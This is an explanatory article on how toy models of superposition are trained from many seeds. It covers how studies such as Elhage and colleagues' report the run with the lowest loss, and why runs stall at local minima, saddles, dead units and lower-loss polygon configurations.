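# Seed selection, local minima and the reporting of lowest-loss solutions in toy neural networks

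## Toy models, derived optima and random seeds

In neural network research, a toy model is a network that learns from artificial data instead of text or images and is small enough that a researcher can derive its best weights or list the candidates. The researcher works out on paper which weights give the smallest error, trains the network from many random starting points, and checks whether the trained weights look like the derived ones. Different starting points can lead to different final weights, so researchers often compare only the run with the smallest error to the derivation. Judging how much this comparison proves requires a few ideas from optimisation, which are easiest to see in very small examples.

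### Loss, gradient descent and where it stops

The weights of a network are the numbers that training adjusts. For any setting of the weights, the loss is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones, averaged over the inputs. Gradient descent starts from some setting and computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises most steeply. It then moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction and repeats the process from there thousands of times. Researchers often estimate the gradient from a small random batch of inputs at each step, which adds noise to the path the weights take.

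Each gradient descent step depends only on the gradient at the current weights, so the weights stop moving where the gradient is zero. Such a point is called a critical point and can be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle. A global minimum has the lowest loss of all possible weights. A local minimum has a loss no higher than that of any nearby weights. Here, the term refers only to minima that are not global, so weights with a lower loss exist elsewhere.

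Both kinds of minimum appear in the function f(x) = x·cos(πx), for x between −1 and 2, which is an example in the *Optimization and Deep Learning* chapter of the open textbook Dive into Deep Learning. It has a shallow local minimum near x = −0.27, where f is about −0.18, and a global minimum near x = 1.09, where f is about −1.05. A hump at x = 0.27 separates them. With small steps, gradient descent ends at the shallow minimum from any start left of the hump and at the global minimum from any start right of it. The set of starts that lead to a given minimum is called its basin of attraction. If the start is drawn uniformly from the whole range, the chance of ending at the global minimum is the width of its basin divided by the width of the range, which is (2 − 0.27)/3, or about 58 per cent, regardless of how deep the minimum is.

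A saddle is a critical point from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. For example, x² − y² has a saddle at (0, 0), where it has a minimum along x and a maximum along y. Gradient descent rarely ends at a saddle, because a small disturbance sets it moving again, but it can spend a long time nearby, where the slope is close to zero. The slope can also be tiny with no critical point nearby. In another example from Dive into Deep Learning, tanh(x) has a slope of only 0.0013 at x = 4. A training run with a poor final loss may therefore be at a local minimum, or it may still be crossing a plateau when training stops. The final loss alone does not distinguish these cases, and the term "stalled run" covers any run that ends clearly above the lowest known loss, whatever the cause.

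### Seeds and hit rates

Computers produce random numbers from a formula, and a seed is the number that starts it. The same seed gives the same sequence. In a training script, the seed fixes the random choices, most importantly the starting weights, and often the artificial data and the order of the batches too. A run is one complete training of a network from one seed. *Even Smaller Models of Superposition*, a public notebook by danibalcells about a network with two inputs, sets the seed to 44 before every experiment.

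A seed is meaningful only for the software and machine that use it. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018) states that identical seeds may give different results on a CPU and a GPU, and that identical results are not guaranteed from one release to the next. Another laboratory can hope to reproduce the hit rate, which is the probability that a single run, under a stated training procedure, ends at the configuration that is best according to the theory.

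The definition of a hit rate has to include the training procedure, because a different step size, a different spread of starting weights or a longer run can change the rate while the loss function stays the same. In *toy models of superposition 2*, Neubauer and Assis trained a six-input network from 200 seeds per setting. After a few extra runs, they suspected that a larger step size would have led more runs to the best configuration.

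### The toy model of superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known model of this kind. Single neurons in large networks often respond to several unrelated properties of the input. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The researchers built a network whose features they had generated themselves, so they could demonstrate superposition directly and work out when it is beneficial.

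The input is a list of n numbers, x₁ to xₙ, which are the features. Each is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, all values being equally likely. It is convenient to write p = 1 − S for the probability that a feature is active. A matrix W with m rows and n columns, where m is smaller than n, squeezes the input into m hidden numbers, h = Wx. The transpose of the same matrix, Wᵀ, expands them to n numbers again:

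output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here b is a list of n adjustable constants, the biases, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others alone. The task is to return the input unchanged. The loss is the squared difference between each feature's input and output values, multiplied by an importance that the researcher sets for that feature, then summed over the features and averaged over inputs.

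Column i of W is the vector in the hidden space along which the network stores feature i. Without the ReLU, the network gains nothing from overlap between these vectors, and its best solution is to keep the m most important features and discard the rest. The ReLU makes overlap less harmful because it can remove negative interference.

Rotating all the feature vectors together leaves WᵀW unchanged, so every output stays the same. Swapping two features of equal importance and sparsity, along with their biases, also leaves the loss unchanged. Many weight settings therefore reach the same lowest loss. Settings that differ only by these symmetries count as the same configuration, and a researcher who asks whether a run found the derived weights is asking whether it found the derived configuration.

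In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained a version of the model with 10,000 features, of which 50 were active on average. They compared the trained networks with a prediction obtained by minimising an approximate formula for the loss.

### Deriving an optimum in the smallest case

With two equally important features, one hidden dimension and no biases, W is a pair of numbers. Elhage and colleagues considered three natural choices for it. [1, 0] keeps the first feature and drops the second. [0, 1] does the reverse. Since the features are equally important, this is the same configuration with the labels swapped. [1, −1] stores both features in opposite directions along a line.

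With W = [1, 0], the hidden number is x₁ and the output is (x₁, 0). The model reconstructs the first feature exactly, so the squared error is x₂². The second feature is active with probability p, and when active it is uniformly random between 0 and 1, so its average square is 1/3 and the loss is p/3.

With W = [1, −1], the hidden number is x₁ − x₂. The first output is ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and the second is ReLU(x₂ − x₁). When only x₁ is active, the outputs are correctly x₁ and zero, because the ReLU turns the −x₁ in the second output into zero. The same holds when only x₂ is active. When both features are active, they partly cancel. If x₁ is larger, the outputs are x₁ − x₂ and zero, and each misses its target by x₂. The squared error is therefore twice the square of the smaller value. That square averages 1/6 for two random numbers between 0 and 1, so the mean error in this case is 1/3. Both features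 are active with probability p², so the loss is p²/3.

| Active features | Probability | Mean squared error of [1, 0] | Mean squared error of [1, −1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first | p(1 − p) | 0 | 0 |
| Only the second | p(1 − p) | 1/3 | 0 |
| Both | p² | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Loss over all inputs | | p/3 | p²/3 |

The configurations [1, 0] and [1, −1] do equally badly when both features are active. They differ only on inputs where the second feature alone is active. At p = 0.1, the loss is 0.0333 for [1, 0] and ten times lower, 0.0033, for [1, −1], because only one input in a hundred has both features active.

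Unequal importance can reverse which solution has the lower loss. If the second feature has an importance I below 1, dropping it gives a loss of I·p/3 and storing both features gives (1 + I)p²/6. The two losses are equal at p = 2I/(1 + I), which is about 0.18 for I = 0.1. The network achieves a lower loss by storing both features when p is below this value, and by dropping the second when p is above it. Elhage and colleagues used closed-form losses to map such boundaries, trained networks across the same range of importance and sparsity, and saw a similarly abrupt change in the trained weights.

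A derived optimum is the configuration with the lowest loss according to such a calculation. It may not be the true optimum, because the calculation compares only a chosen list of candidates. Even in the two-feature case, [1, −1] is not exactly the global minimum. At p = 0.1, multiplying both weights by 1.007 lowers the loss from 0.00333 to 0.00332, because slightly larger outputs make up for some of the cancellation. That correction is trivial, but omitting a candidate can cause a larger error. For three features in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues compared four candidates and left out the one in which all three features share the plane. For three equal features, that arrangement is an equilateral triangle, which they describe elsewhere in the same work as the optimal strategy.

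A more basic limit is that the calculation ranks configurations but doesn't predict where training ends. Neither p/3 nor p²/3 depends on the starting weights, step size or seed, so the ranking would hold even if every run ended at a worse configuration. In this same two-feature model, gradient descent from some starting weights stops at a loss well above p²/3.

### Several critical points in one loss function

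With two hidden dimensions, the stored features become points in a plane and the configurations become polygons. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) derives an exact formula for the loss in the limit of extreme sparsity, where each input has exactly one active feature, and proves that several regular polygons are critical points. For six features, a hexagon has a loss of 0.04819, and a pentagon that drops the sixth feature has a loss of 0.06874.

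Most of the pentagon's loss comes from the dropped feature, by the same calculation as for two features. The dropped feature is the active one in a sixth of the inputs, with an average squared error of 1/3, which contributes 0.0556. A variant of the pentagon has a slightly lower loss, 0.06180, because it uses a bias of 1/12 to always output the missing feature's average value. All three configurations have zero gradient, so a researcher who knows only that a network has stopped changing cannot conclude that it has reached the best of them.

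The ranking also depends on the type of input. Neubauer and Assis used features that are either 0 or 1. When exactly one feature is active, a hexagon with vectors of length √2 and biases of −1 reproduces every input without error. On the inputs of Chen and colleagues, where the active feature can take any value between 0 and 1, the same weights have a loss of 0.083, which is worse than the pentagon's. Two studies of the same network can therefore derive different optima, and comparing a derived optimum with training runs is meaningful only if both use the same data.

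### The question behind the comparison

Elhage and colleagues found networks with two hidden dimensions hard to train. To get clean results in one experiment, they trained each network several times and kept the solution with the lowest loss. This is an example of best-of-N reporting, in which a researcher trains N runs and shows or analyses only the one with the lowest loss.

Suppose a researcher trains the two-feature network ten times at p = 0.1. All ten runs might end near [1, −1], or one might end there while the other nine stop at a loss several times higher. Best-of-N reporting would give the same published result in both cases, a loss of about 0.0033 and two opposite weights, in close agreement with the calculation. But a prediction that training ends at [1, −1] would have succeeded in all ten runs in the first case and in only one in the second. Does a match between the best run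 and the derived optimum confirm a prediction about training, or does it show only that no run found a lower loss than the calculation did?

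## Which runs published studies kept and showed

How much a reader can learn from a best-of-N result depends on what the researchers did with the other runs. In a single paper, Elhage and colleagues averaged nearly all the runs in one experiment, plotted the inferior runs as data in another, and showed one network out of a thousand in a third. These choices affect what a comparison with theory can test.

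### Dropping the worst run and averaging the rest

For the network with two features and one hidden dimension, Elhage and colleagues compared trained networks with their calculated map of the best configurations. They fixed the importance of the first feature at 1, then varied the importance of the second from 0.1 to 10 along one axis and the sparsity of both features along the other. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the other nine. They said this was to reduce noise. The colours of the diagram show whether the networks did not represent the second feature, stored it in superposition or used the whole dimension for it.

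This rule removes at most one stalled run per point. If three of the ten runs stall at the same inferior configuration, one is discarded and the other two shift the average two ninths of the way from the derived configuration towards the inferior one. If nine runs stall, eight stay in the average and largely determine the colour. The diagram could therefore have contradicted the theory even if one run at every point had found the derived optimum. It showed the same kind of abrupt change as the calculated map, which suggests that most runs at most points ended near the configuration that the calculation ranks first. This is coarse evidence about training, because readers have to compare colours by eye and Elhage and colleagues did not count the runs that disagreed.

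The comparison is hardest to interpret where the three regions meet and the trained diagram is blurry. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath, then a research scientist at DeepMind, derived the exact expected loss of this network without biases. He found that the minimum moves smoothly between configurations in that area, which would blur the diagram even if every run reached it. He also found settings with two minima, and noted that near a boundary the lower one can have a much smaller basin of attraction. Averaging runs from both basins would also produce intermediate colours. One could distinguish these two causes using the weights from individual runs, but not from the average alone.

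McGrath's calculation also produced a minimum that was missing from the list of candidates, with both weights near 1/√2. The hidden number is then proportional to x₁ + x₂, and the network returns half the sum for each feature. For equally important features, a short calculation gives a loss of p(1 − p)/3 + p²/12, where p is the probability that a feature is active. This is lower than the p²/3 loss of [1, −1] when p exceeds 4/7. Elhage and colleagues replied that they had not realised this could be a solution when the features are uncorrelated. Their trained networks had biases, so they may have reached a different solution, but an unexpected configuration would be hard to detect in an average over nine runs.

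McGrath and Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research each reproduced the phase-diagram experiments with their own code, using the description in an early draft. The agreement with theory is therefore unlikely to depend on a lucky set of seeds. Elhage and colleagues drew a similar diagram for three features in two dimensions, but did not restate how many runs they used for each point.

### Keeping the run with the lowest loss

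Averaging works badly when runs end in different shapes, because the average of two shapes may be a shape that no network learned. Elhage and colleagues had this problem with five features in two dimensions. When all five features are equally important and active with probability 0.05, the best arrangement is a regular pentagon. When they made one feature more frequent, the others moved away from it. When they made it rare enough, the network dropped it and arranged the other four as two pairs of opposite vectors.

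In this experiment, Elhage and colleagues fitted the model several times and kept the solution with the lowest loss, because gradient descent was much harder than with even three hidden dimensions. They also rotated the solutions into a common position before drawing them, which does not change the configuration.

Elhage and colleagues made good use of the higher-loss fits. Runs that end at the pentagon have a different loss from runs that end at the two pairs, so a scatter plot of the runs traces one loss curve for each arrangement. The best arrangement changes where the curves cross. Past the crossing, the pentagon is no longer optimal, and its loss can be seen only from runs that got stuck there. They took the crossing as direct confirmation of a first-order phase change, in which the best solution switches abruptly from one arrangement to another.

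Selection does not weaken that claim, which is about the loss function, but the curves do not show how training usually ends. Elhage and colleagues did not state how many runs they did at each setting or how many reached each arrangement. Counting points in the plot is unreliable because runs that reach the same arrangement at the same setting have nearly the same loss, so their points overlap.

They selected most heavily in an experiment on a slightly different network, which applies a ReLU to the hidden numbers as well as to the outputs:

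h = ReLU(Wx), output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

With this change, rotating the feature vectors alters the outputs, so each hidden number has its own meaning and researchers can ask which features each neuron stores. Elhage and colleagues used ten features and five neurons, made each feature three quarters as important as the one before, and varied the sparsity. They found these small networks hard to optimise. For each network in the figure, they trained 1,000 and showed the one with the lowest loss.

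They gave two further reasons for this choice. The lowest-loss solutions show more structure in how features line up with neurons, and they reveal ranges of sparsity over which the best solution keeps the same configuration. These ranges would be hard to see if each panel showed an arbitrary run, because a reader could not tell whether a difference between neighbouring panels came from sparsity or from the seed.

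Elhage and colleagues had no derived optimum for this network, so they used the best of the thousand runs instead. A search of this kind can miss a configuration that training seldom reaches. Separate searches at neighbouring sparsities found the same configuration, which makes such a miss somewhat less likely, but every search could still have missed a better one.

Elhage and colleagues' only remark about the other 999 runs is that typical solutions are "often similar" to the ones with the lowest loss. They gave no measure of similarity and did not report how often it occurred. The remark matters most for their broadest finding, that neurons storing a single feature give way to neurons storing several as sparsity increases. If typical networks show the same shift, the finding describes what training usually produces as well as the best solutions. Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student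 in Tübingen, replicated this part of the paper and reported identical findings, which supports the view that the shift is typical. However, his published comment does not state how many networks he trained or which ones he compared. The exact configurations in the figure may not be typical, because solutions could be "often similar" even if most runs had a few features in the wrong place.

### Selecting on one loss and reporting another

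Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained the original type of network on limited sets of T examples instead of an unlimited supply. Each example had 10,000 features, of which about ten were active, and most of the networks had two hidden dimensions. For "some experiments", they trained several networks with different starting weights and kept the one with the lowest training loss, to avoid local minima. They did not say which experiments or how many networks they trained for each. They added that the results depended much less on such precautions with more than three hidden dimensions.

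Elsewhere in the same work, they trained four networks on different random datasets for each dataset size and plotted the mean test loss, which is the error on new examples. They did the same for each combination of dataset size and hidden dimension. They averaged because some random datasets are easier to memorise than others, and they wanted to be sure the result was not a fluke.

Henighan and colleagues regarded variation from the starting weights as a failure of optimisation and removed it by selection, but they regarded variation from the dataset as part of the phenomenon and averaged over it. This is sensible for studying the best network for a typical dataset. It is less suitable for predicting the result of one ordinary training run, where the starting weights are as much a matter of chance as the data.

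With few training examples, these networks memorise, arranging the hidden vectors of the T examples as a regular polygon with T corners. With many examples, they store five of the features as a pentagon and largely ignore the rest. Both strategies reduce training loss, but only the second helps on new examples. Near the transition between the two, picking the run with the lowest training loss could therefore favour networks that memorise, and the selected network may not have the lowest test loss.

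For small datasets, Henighan and colleagues compared their networks with the prediction that each of T examples arranged in a regular polygon takes up 2/T of a dimension, or 0.4 for five examples. The trained networks matched this prediction, but readers do not know whether those networks were typical or the best of several.

Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, tried to replicate the results by following the published description. He found the same sequence of memorisation, a messy middle range and then general features, but the numbers differed considerably. General features appeared at about 20,000 examples in his networks and 5,000 in the original ones. His test losses in the middle range went as high as 5,000, compared with about 1.01 in the original. Jermyn got the same differences in repeated runs, so an unlucky seed on his side does not explain them. Henighan and colleagues suspected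 a difference in some training setting but could not identify it. A replicator cannot copy an unspecified selection step, but nobody has shown that this caused the gap.

### Choosing a run for its behaviour

Researchers also choose runs to illustrate a phenomenon, regardless of loss. To show how features jump between arrangements during training, Elhage and colleagues picked one network in which all the features ended in opposite pairs. They also followed six features in three dimensions until the vectors formed an octahedron. They said this was one of a few paths that training takes, and described in words where the others diverge. Such a figure proves that the behaviour can occur. The description of the other paths stops readers from assuming that every run looks like the one in the figure, but it doesn't include how often each path occurs.

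Reporting how often selected solutions occur takes little space. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment by Sharma and colleagues on networks that must repeat an input after a delay. Much of the geometric analysis concerns selected solutions with two hidden dimensions. Sharma and colleagues also reported the share of trained networks that had the analysed geometries, which ranged from roughly 8 to 54 per cent. Readers can therefore tell that the geometry in the figures is a minority outcome in at least some settings.

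### One seed per setting

Training only one network per setting leaves no runs to discard, which removes selection but doesn't directly show readers how much the seed matters. To check this, Guo and colleagues first repeated several settings with ten seeds and measured the spread of the loss and of the fraction of features that the network represents. They calculated this fraction from the lengths s of the feature vectors as (Σs²)²/Σs⁴, divided by the number of features. If k vectors have the same length and the rest are zero, (Σs²)²/Σs⁴ equals k.

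The researchers used one seed for most settings and left out most error bars because, in every setting they checked, the standard deviation between seeds was too small to see in their figures. They knew that a check at convenient settings might not hold at the transition between partial and full representation, where theory suggests that fluctuations grow. The spread in the represented fraction rose slightly below the transition, but the relative spread in the loss had no peak there.

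The size of the networks probably helps explain why the results vary little between seeds. With 10,000 interchangeable features, both quantities are totals over many vectors, so differences in how individual features are represented tend to cancel. Two seeds may lead a network to represent different features and still give the same fraction. The ten-seed check therefore supports using one seed for these totals, but it would not justify doing so in a network with five features, where a single misplaced vector changes the whole arrangement.

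Agreement between seeds also does not prove that the runs reached the minimum, since they may all stop short of it in the same way. Guo and colleagues describe a small example. When a network ignores a feature, its best output for that feature is the feature's average value. In the trained networks, the bias for such a feature usually ended up negative, so the output was zero. The ReLU is flat there, so the gradient vanishes and training can't correct the bias. With 50 of the 10,000 features active on average, this adds about 0.000025 to a loss of 0.0067 for each ignored feature, or 0.4 per cent. Guo and colleagues rightly call it negligible, but ten seeds with this defect would agree closely.

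Two studies of a different toy model show the value of a seed check. The model has 50 hidden neurons and has to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs. An obvious solution computes 50 of these perfectly and ignores the rest, so researchers use its loss as a baseline for trained networks. An initial study found a loss below this baseline, which suggested that the network was computing more functions than it had neurons. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to an unintended term in the task that mixes the inputs together. The advantage grew with the size of this term and vanished when they removed it.

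Shi and colleagues describe the evidence as single-run curves without reported seeds or error bars. A steady trend across many sizes of the mixing term is still hard to produce by chance, because each point is a separate run and neighbouring points act as partial repeats. The position of the peak, near a mixing scale of 0.03, is less secure. The absence of any gain without mixing is the least secure, since a run can fail to beat the obvious solution either because nothing better exists or because training did not find it. Bhagat and colleagues partly addressed this by training a network with mixing and then continuing without it. The advantage disappeared there too, so the result does not rest only on runs from random starting weights.

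Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later trained the model without the mixing term and varied the power to which the loss raises each error. Shi and colleagues report that the pair summarised each network by the standard deviation of the error across features, divided by its mean. This ratio is 1 if half the features have no error and the other half all have the same error. Under the usual squared error they measured 0.999, so the networks were again handling half the inputs. With powers from 2.5 to 8, the ratio fell to between 0.028 and 0.046, so the networks spread the error almost evenly.

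Across ten seeds, the ratio varied by at most 0.003. The gap between the two kinds of solution is more than 300 times larger, so the choice of seed can't explain it. The check covers how evenly the networks treat the features, but it doesn't by itself show that all ten networks assign features to neurons in the same way. Similarly, the totals Guo and colleagues measured don't show which features a network represents.

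### What readers can recover about the other runs

Published code does not always fill these gaps. Elhage and colleagues released a notebook that reproduces some of their main diagrams, but warned that it is not comprehensive because they had to rewrite their code to run outside their own systems. To find out what happened to the discarded runs for the other results, a reader has to train new ones.

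| Experiment | Runs per setting | What the researchers showed | What a reader can recover | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues, two features in one dimension | 10 | Average of 9, without the highest loss | Whether most runs roughly agree with theory | Individual weights and the number of stalled runs |
| Elhage and colleagues, five features in two dimensions | Several | Lowest-loss fit, with inferior fits in a scatter plot | Losses of the rival arrangements | Number of fits and the share at each arrangement |
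| Elhage and colleagues, ReLU hidden layer | 1,000 | Lowest-loss network | That typical solutions are often similar | How often, and how similar |
| Henighan and colleagues, some experiments | Several | Network with the lowest training loss | The reason for selecting | Which experiments, how many runs and their losses |
| Henighan and colleagues, test-loss curves | 4 | Average test loss | The typical level of the loss | How often single runs stalled |
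| Guo and colleagues | 1 for most, 10 for several | Single runs, with the spread for checked settings | Spread of the loss and of the represented fraction | Spread at unchecked settings |
| Bhagat and colleagues | 1, according to Shi and colleagues | Single-run curves | Consistency between neighbouring points | Spread between seeds |
| Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim | 10 | Evenness of the error, with its variation | Stability of that measure | Whether the assignment of features to neurons is equally stable |

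## How a training run comes to rest above the minimum loss

In toy models of superposition, some runs stop at true local minima, and others are still crossing a very flat region when training ends. The clearest example of a local minimum is in the two-feature network without biases, where a short calculation shows that at least half of all small random starts end at the wrong configuration.

### A trap with two weights

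The network computes one hidden number, h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and returns ReLU(w₁h) and ReLU(w₂h). For sparse features, its best weights are close to [1, −1], with a loss of about p²/3, where p is the probability that a feature is active.

If both weights are positive, h is never negative, because the features are never negative, and so w₁h and w₂h are never negative either. If both weights are negative, h is negative or zero, and multiplying it by a negative weight gives a positive number or zero. The ReLU therefore clips nothing while the weights have the same sign, and the network is linear.

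The squared error of the linear network on one input is (x₁ − w₁h)² + (x₂ − w₂h)². This multiplies out to x₁² + x₂² − (2 − r²)h², where r² = w₁² + w₂² is the squared length of the weight vector. The average of x₁² is p/3, and so is the average of x₂². The average of x₁x₂ is p²/4, because both features must be active and each then averages 1/2. The loss is therefore

L = 2p/3 − (2 − r²)(r²p/3 + w₁w₂p²/2)

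For any length r below √2, the loss is lowest when the product w₁w₂ is largest, which happens when the weights are equal. Then w₁w₂ = r²/2, and the loss becomes 2p/3 − r²(2 − r²)(p/3 + p²/4). The factor r²(2 − r²) reaches its maximum of 1 at r = 1. The lowest loss for weights of the same sign is therefore p/3 − p²/4, at (1, 1)/√2, or about (0.71, 0.71). At p = 0.1 this loss is 0.0308, compared with 0.0033 for [1, −1].

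To get from there to [1, −1], one weight has to pass through zero. On the edge of the region, where w₂ = 0 and w₁ is positive, the slope of the loss in the direction of w₂ is

∂L/∂w₂ = −w₁(2 − w₁²)p²/2

This is negative while w₁² is below 2, so the loss falls as w₂ increases, and gradient descent pushes w₂ back up. A small positive w₂ makes the second output slightly positive whenever the first feature is active. When both features are active, this reduces the loss, relative to an output of zero, by an amount proportional to w₂. When only the first feature is active, the positive output is an error, but the loss it adds is proportional to w₂², which is negligible near the edge.

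The same argument applies to the edge w₁ = 0. The length r also moves steadily towards 1, so a run that starts with r² below 2 never reaches weights large enough to change the sign of the slope at the edge. With small steps, every such run whose weights start with the same sign ends at (1, 1)/√2 or its mirror image (−1, −1)/√2. This point would be the global minimum if the network had no ReLU.

The barrier around this local minimum is low. Every path out of the region crosses an edge, and the lowest loss on an edge is p/3, at [1, 0]. At p = 0.1, a run would have to climb from a loss of 0.0308 to 0.0333 before it could descend to 0.0033, and gradient descent with small steps never makes that climb.

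If each starting weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, both have the same sign in half of all runs, so at least half of small starts stall. The true share is higher because some runs that start with opposite signs cross into the trap. For w₁ between 0 and 1 and w₂ just below zero, the slope is approximately −w₁(1 − w₁²)p²/2, which also pushes w₂ upwards. At p = 0.1, a run that starts at (0.1, −0.001) crosses into the trap and stalls. This is more common with smaller starting weights, because w₂ is pushed upwards for longer before w₁ gets close to 1.

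### The exact solution and the effect of biases

McGrath's exact solution, which Elhage and colleagues printed with their paper, covers opposite signs as well. It treats the cases where a feature is exactly zero separately from the cases where it is spread between 0 and 1. It then replaces each ReLU by an ordinary linear function, integrated only over the inputs where that function is positive. With weights [s, −s], the line x₁ = x₂ divides the square of possible inputs into two triangles. In each triangle one output is zero and the other is linear, so the integrals are easy:

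L = (2/3)p(1 − p)(1 − s²)² + p²(2/3 − s²/2 + s⁴/6)

At s = 1 this gives p²/3, as before.

McGrath called the solution with equal signs the "confused feature" regime and found it where features are often active and both are important. The change between this solution and the one with opposite signs appeared to be discontinuous, as expected if they are separate minima and the lower loss switches from one to the other. For equally important features, the calculation above also shows that the same-sign solution remains a local minimum for every p between 0 and 1, even when features are sparse and [1, −1] has a tenth of its loss or less.

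McGrath notes that the global minimum can have the smaller basin of attraction. This is also true far from a transition. When features are equally important, fewer than half of the small initializations lead to the global minimum even at p = 0.1, well below the crossing at p = 4/7.

McGrath's solution leaves out the biases, and including them changes the nature of the trap. Start from (1, 1)/√2 and tilt the weights slightly towards the second feature, so that w₂² = 1/2 + η and w₁² = 1/2 − η. Without biases this raises the loss by p²η²/2. Now also lower the second bias from zero to −β. For small values, this adds p(2 − p)β² − pηβ. The best choice is β = η/(2(2 − p)), and the total change in loss is then

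η²[p²/2 − p/(4(2 − p))]

At p = 0.1 this is −0.008η², so the loss falls and the point is a saddle. The ReLU makes this possible because a negative bias adds no loss on the many inputs where neither feature is active, since the output stays at zero there.

The networks in the phase diagram by Elhage and colleagues had biases, so this trap could delay them but not hold them permanently. At p = 0.1, the curvature in the steepest downward direction is only about −0.03, while the curvature along the length of the weight vector is 0.29. With plain gradient descent and a step size of 0.01, a run near the saddle takes about 8,000 steps to get ten times further away from it. If training ends before then, the final loss is about 0.031 with or without biases, although more training would lower it only for the networks with biases.

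### Polygons that training leaves and polygons that it keeps

With two hidden dimensions, training can stop at many more places. For six features, exactly one of which is active at a time, Chen and colleagues described 18 families of critical points. Each has the shape of a regular polygon, and they differ in the number of corners and in what happens to the features the network does not store.

Each dropped feature adds 0.0556 to the loss, as in the pentagon. A square stores four features perfectly and drops two, so its loss is 0.1111. If one of the four corners also stops producing output, the loss rises to 0.1667. Giving a dropped feature the positive bias of 1/12 lowers the loss by 0.0069.

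Chen and colleagues found that the loss stayed level at these values for long periods during training, then dropped suddenly from one to another. The table lists some of the configurations, each with the next one they observed in training.

| Configuration | Loss | Next configuration observed |
|---|---|---|
| Square with one silent corner and one positive bias | 0.1597 | Square |
| Square | 0.1111 | None |
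| Square with one positive bias | 0.1042 | Pentagon |
| Pentagon | 0.0687 | Pentagon with one positive bias |
| Pentagon with one positive bias | 0.0618 | None |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | None; lowest loss |

The square with one positive bias and the pentagon with one positive bias both produce level stretches in the loss curve, but Chen and colleagues saw runs leave only the square. They computed the curvature of the loss at this pentagon and found that it is positive in every direction except rotation of the whole figure, which never changes the loss. This pentagon is therefore a true local minimum, which explains why runs stay there. Its loss is 28 per cent higher than the hexagon's.

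The ordinary pentagon is also a local minimum, but it has flat directions. Its sixth output is always zero, so small changes to the sixth vector and bias leave the loss unchanged. The curvature is positive in the other directions. Training by small steps would have to raise the loss before it could turn either pentagon into a hexagon.

### Sampling finds the hexagon where training does not

Chen and colleagues also studied this network with Bayesian sampling. A sampler draws many settings of the weights, and the probability of each setting depends on how well it fits n data points and on a prior that favours small weights. Unlike gradient descent, the sampler can accept moves that make the fit worse, so it can cross barriers.

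Low loss is not the only thing that makes a configuration probable. A configuration also gains probability if many slightly different weights fit about equally well. Chen and colleagues approximated the trade-off by

nL + λ log n + c

where the configuration with the smallest value dominates. L is the loss, c is a constant that mainly reflects the prior, and λ measures how tightly the weights are constrained. For the pentagon λ is 7. For the hexagon it is 8.5, because a hexagon fixes three more numbers, namely the two coordinates of the sixth vector and its bias. Each adds one half.

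The hexagon has a lower loss than the pentagon but tighter constraints, so it is favored only when there are many data points. The difference in loss is 0.02055 and the difference in c is 2.75, so the formula predicts the change at n = 601. In the sampling experiments, the hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 data points.

The training runs used 1,000 data points, and at that size most of the sampled weights were hexagons. Yet Chen and colleagues observed no training run that changed from a pentagon to a hexagon, though they noted that the change might occur with a low probability per step. The barrier between the two shapes can explain this difference, whereas the amount of data cannot, because it was the same in both cases.

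Samplers can get stuck as well. Most of the sampling chains began at the pentagon with one positive bias, and they rarely left because, with 4,000 data points, the probability is tightly concentrated around each configuration. Only one of them reached the hexagon. The proportion of hexagons in the sample therefore depended mainly on where the chains had started, much as the outcome of training depends on the seed.

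Chen and colleagues chose where their training runs started to make transitions visible, so the results do not measure how often training reaches the minimum loss. In one set, they started near a square, with a little random noise added to each weight. Their appendix shows the seven runs, out of 30 seeds, that moved between plateaus, and none of the seven ends at a hexagon. In the other set, they started 400 runs from weights that the sampler had drawn with only 100 data points, where high-loss configurations are still common. Neither kind of starting point resembles the small random weights that most researchers use.

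### Dead units

Many of the higher plateaus in this network involve a dead unit, which is an output that is zero for every input. Suppose a feature's vector has length 0.3 and its bias is −0.5. When the feature is fully active, the input to the ReLU is 0.3² − 0.5 = −0.41. Another feature's vector of length 1.17, as in the pentagon, could add at most 0.35 to the bias, if it pointed in the same direction. The input to the ReLU would then be −0.15, so with one active feature at a time the output is always zero.

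The gradient for the bias is zero, as it is for the ignored features in Guo and colleagues' networks, so training does not change the bias. The feature's vector can still move, because the network also uses it to compute the hidden numbers, but moving it can only reduce the error from false signals that the feature causes in other outputs. Once these signals are gone, the vector stops moving. A much longer vector and a higher bias would lower the loss, but the gradient does not lead training there.

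This helps to explain the order of the transitions that Chen and colleagues saw. A dropped feature with a positive bias still has a non-zero output, so it receives a gradient and can become a new corner. The number of dropped features with positive biases falls by one in every transition they list except the step from the pentagon to the pentagon with a positive bias. In that step, a negative bias has to rise, which is possible only if the output is still positive for some inputs.

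Neubauer and Assis saw dead units form directly from the starting weights in runs that began at squares with random noise. A feature that began with a short vector and a large negative bias generally stayed dead. In one run, one such feature did not change at all during training, and the network ended as a triangle. They considered dead units the main reason these runs had a higher average loss than runs started at a hexagon.

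Starting from a good solution for one kind of data did not always lead to the lowest loss on another. Neubauer and Assis started networks at the hexagon that is best for very sparse inputs, then trained them on inputs where most features are active. Some runs ended at a loss of about 0.25 and others at about 0.15. In one run, the biases changed slowly from negative to positive, and the loss took a long time to reach a lower plateau. If training had been shorter, that run would have appeared permanently stuck.

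### Duplicate neurons and valleys without an end

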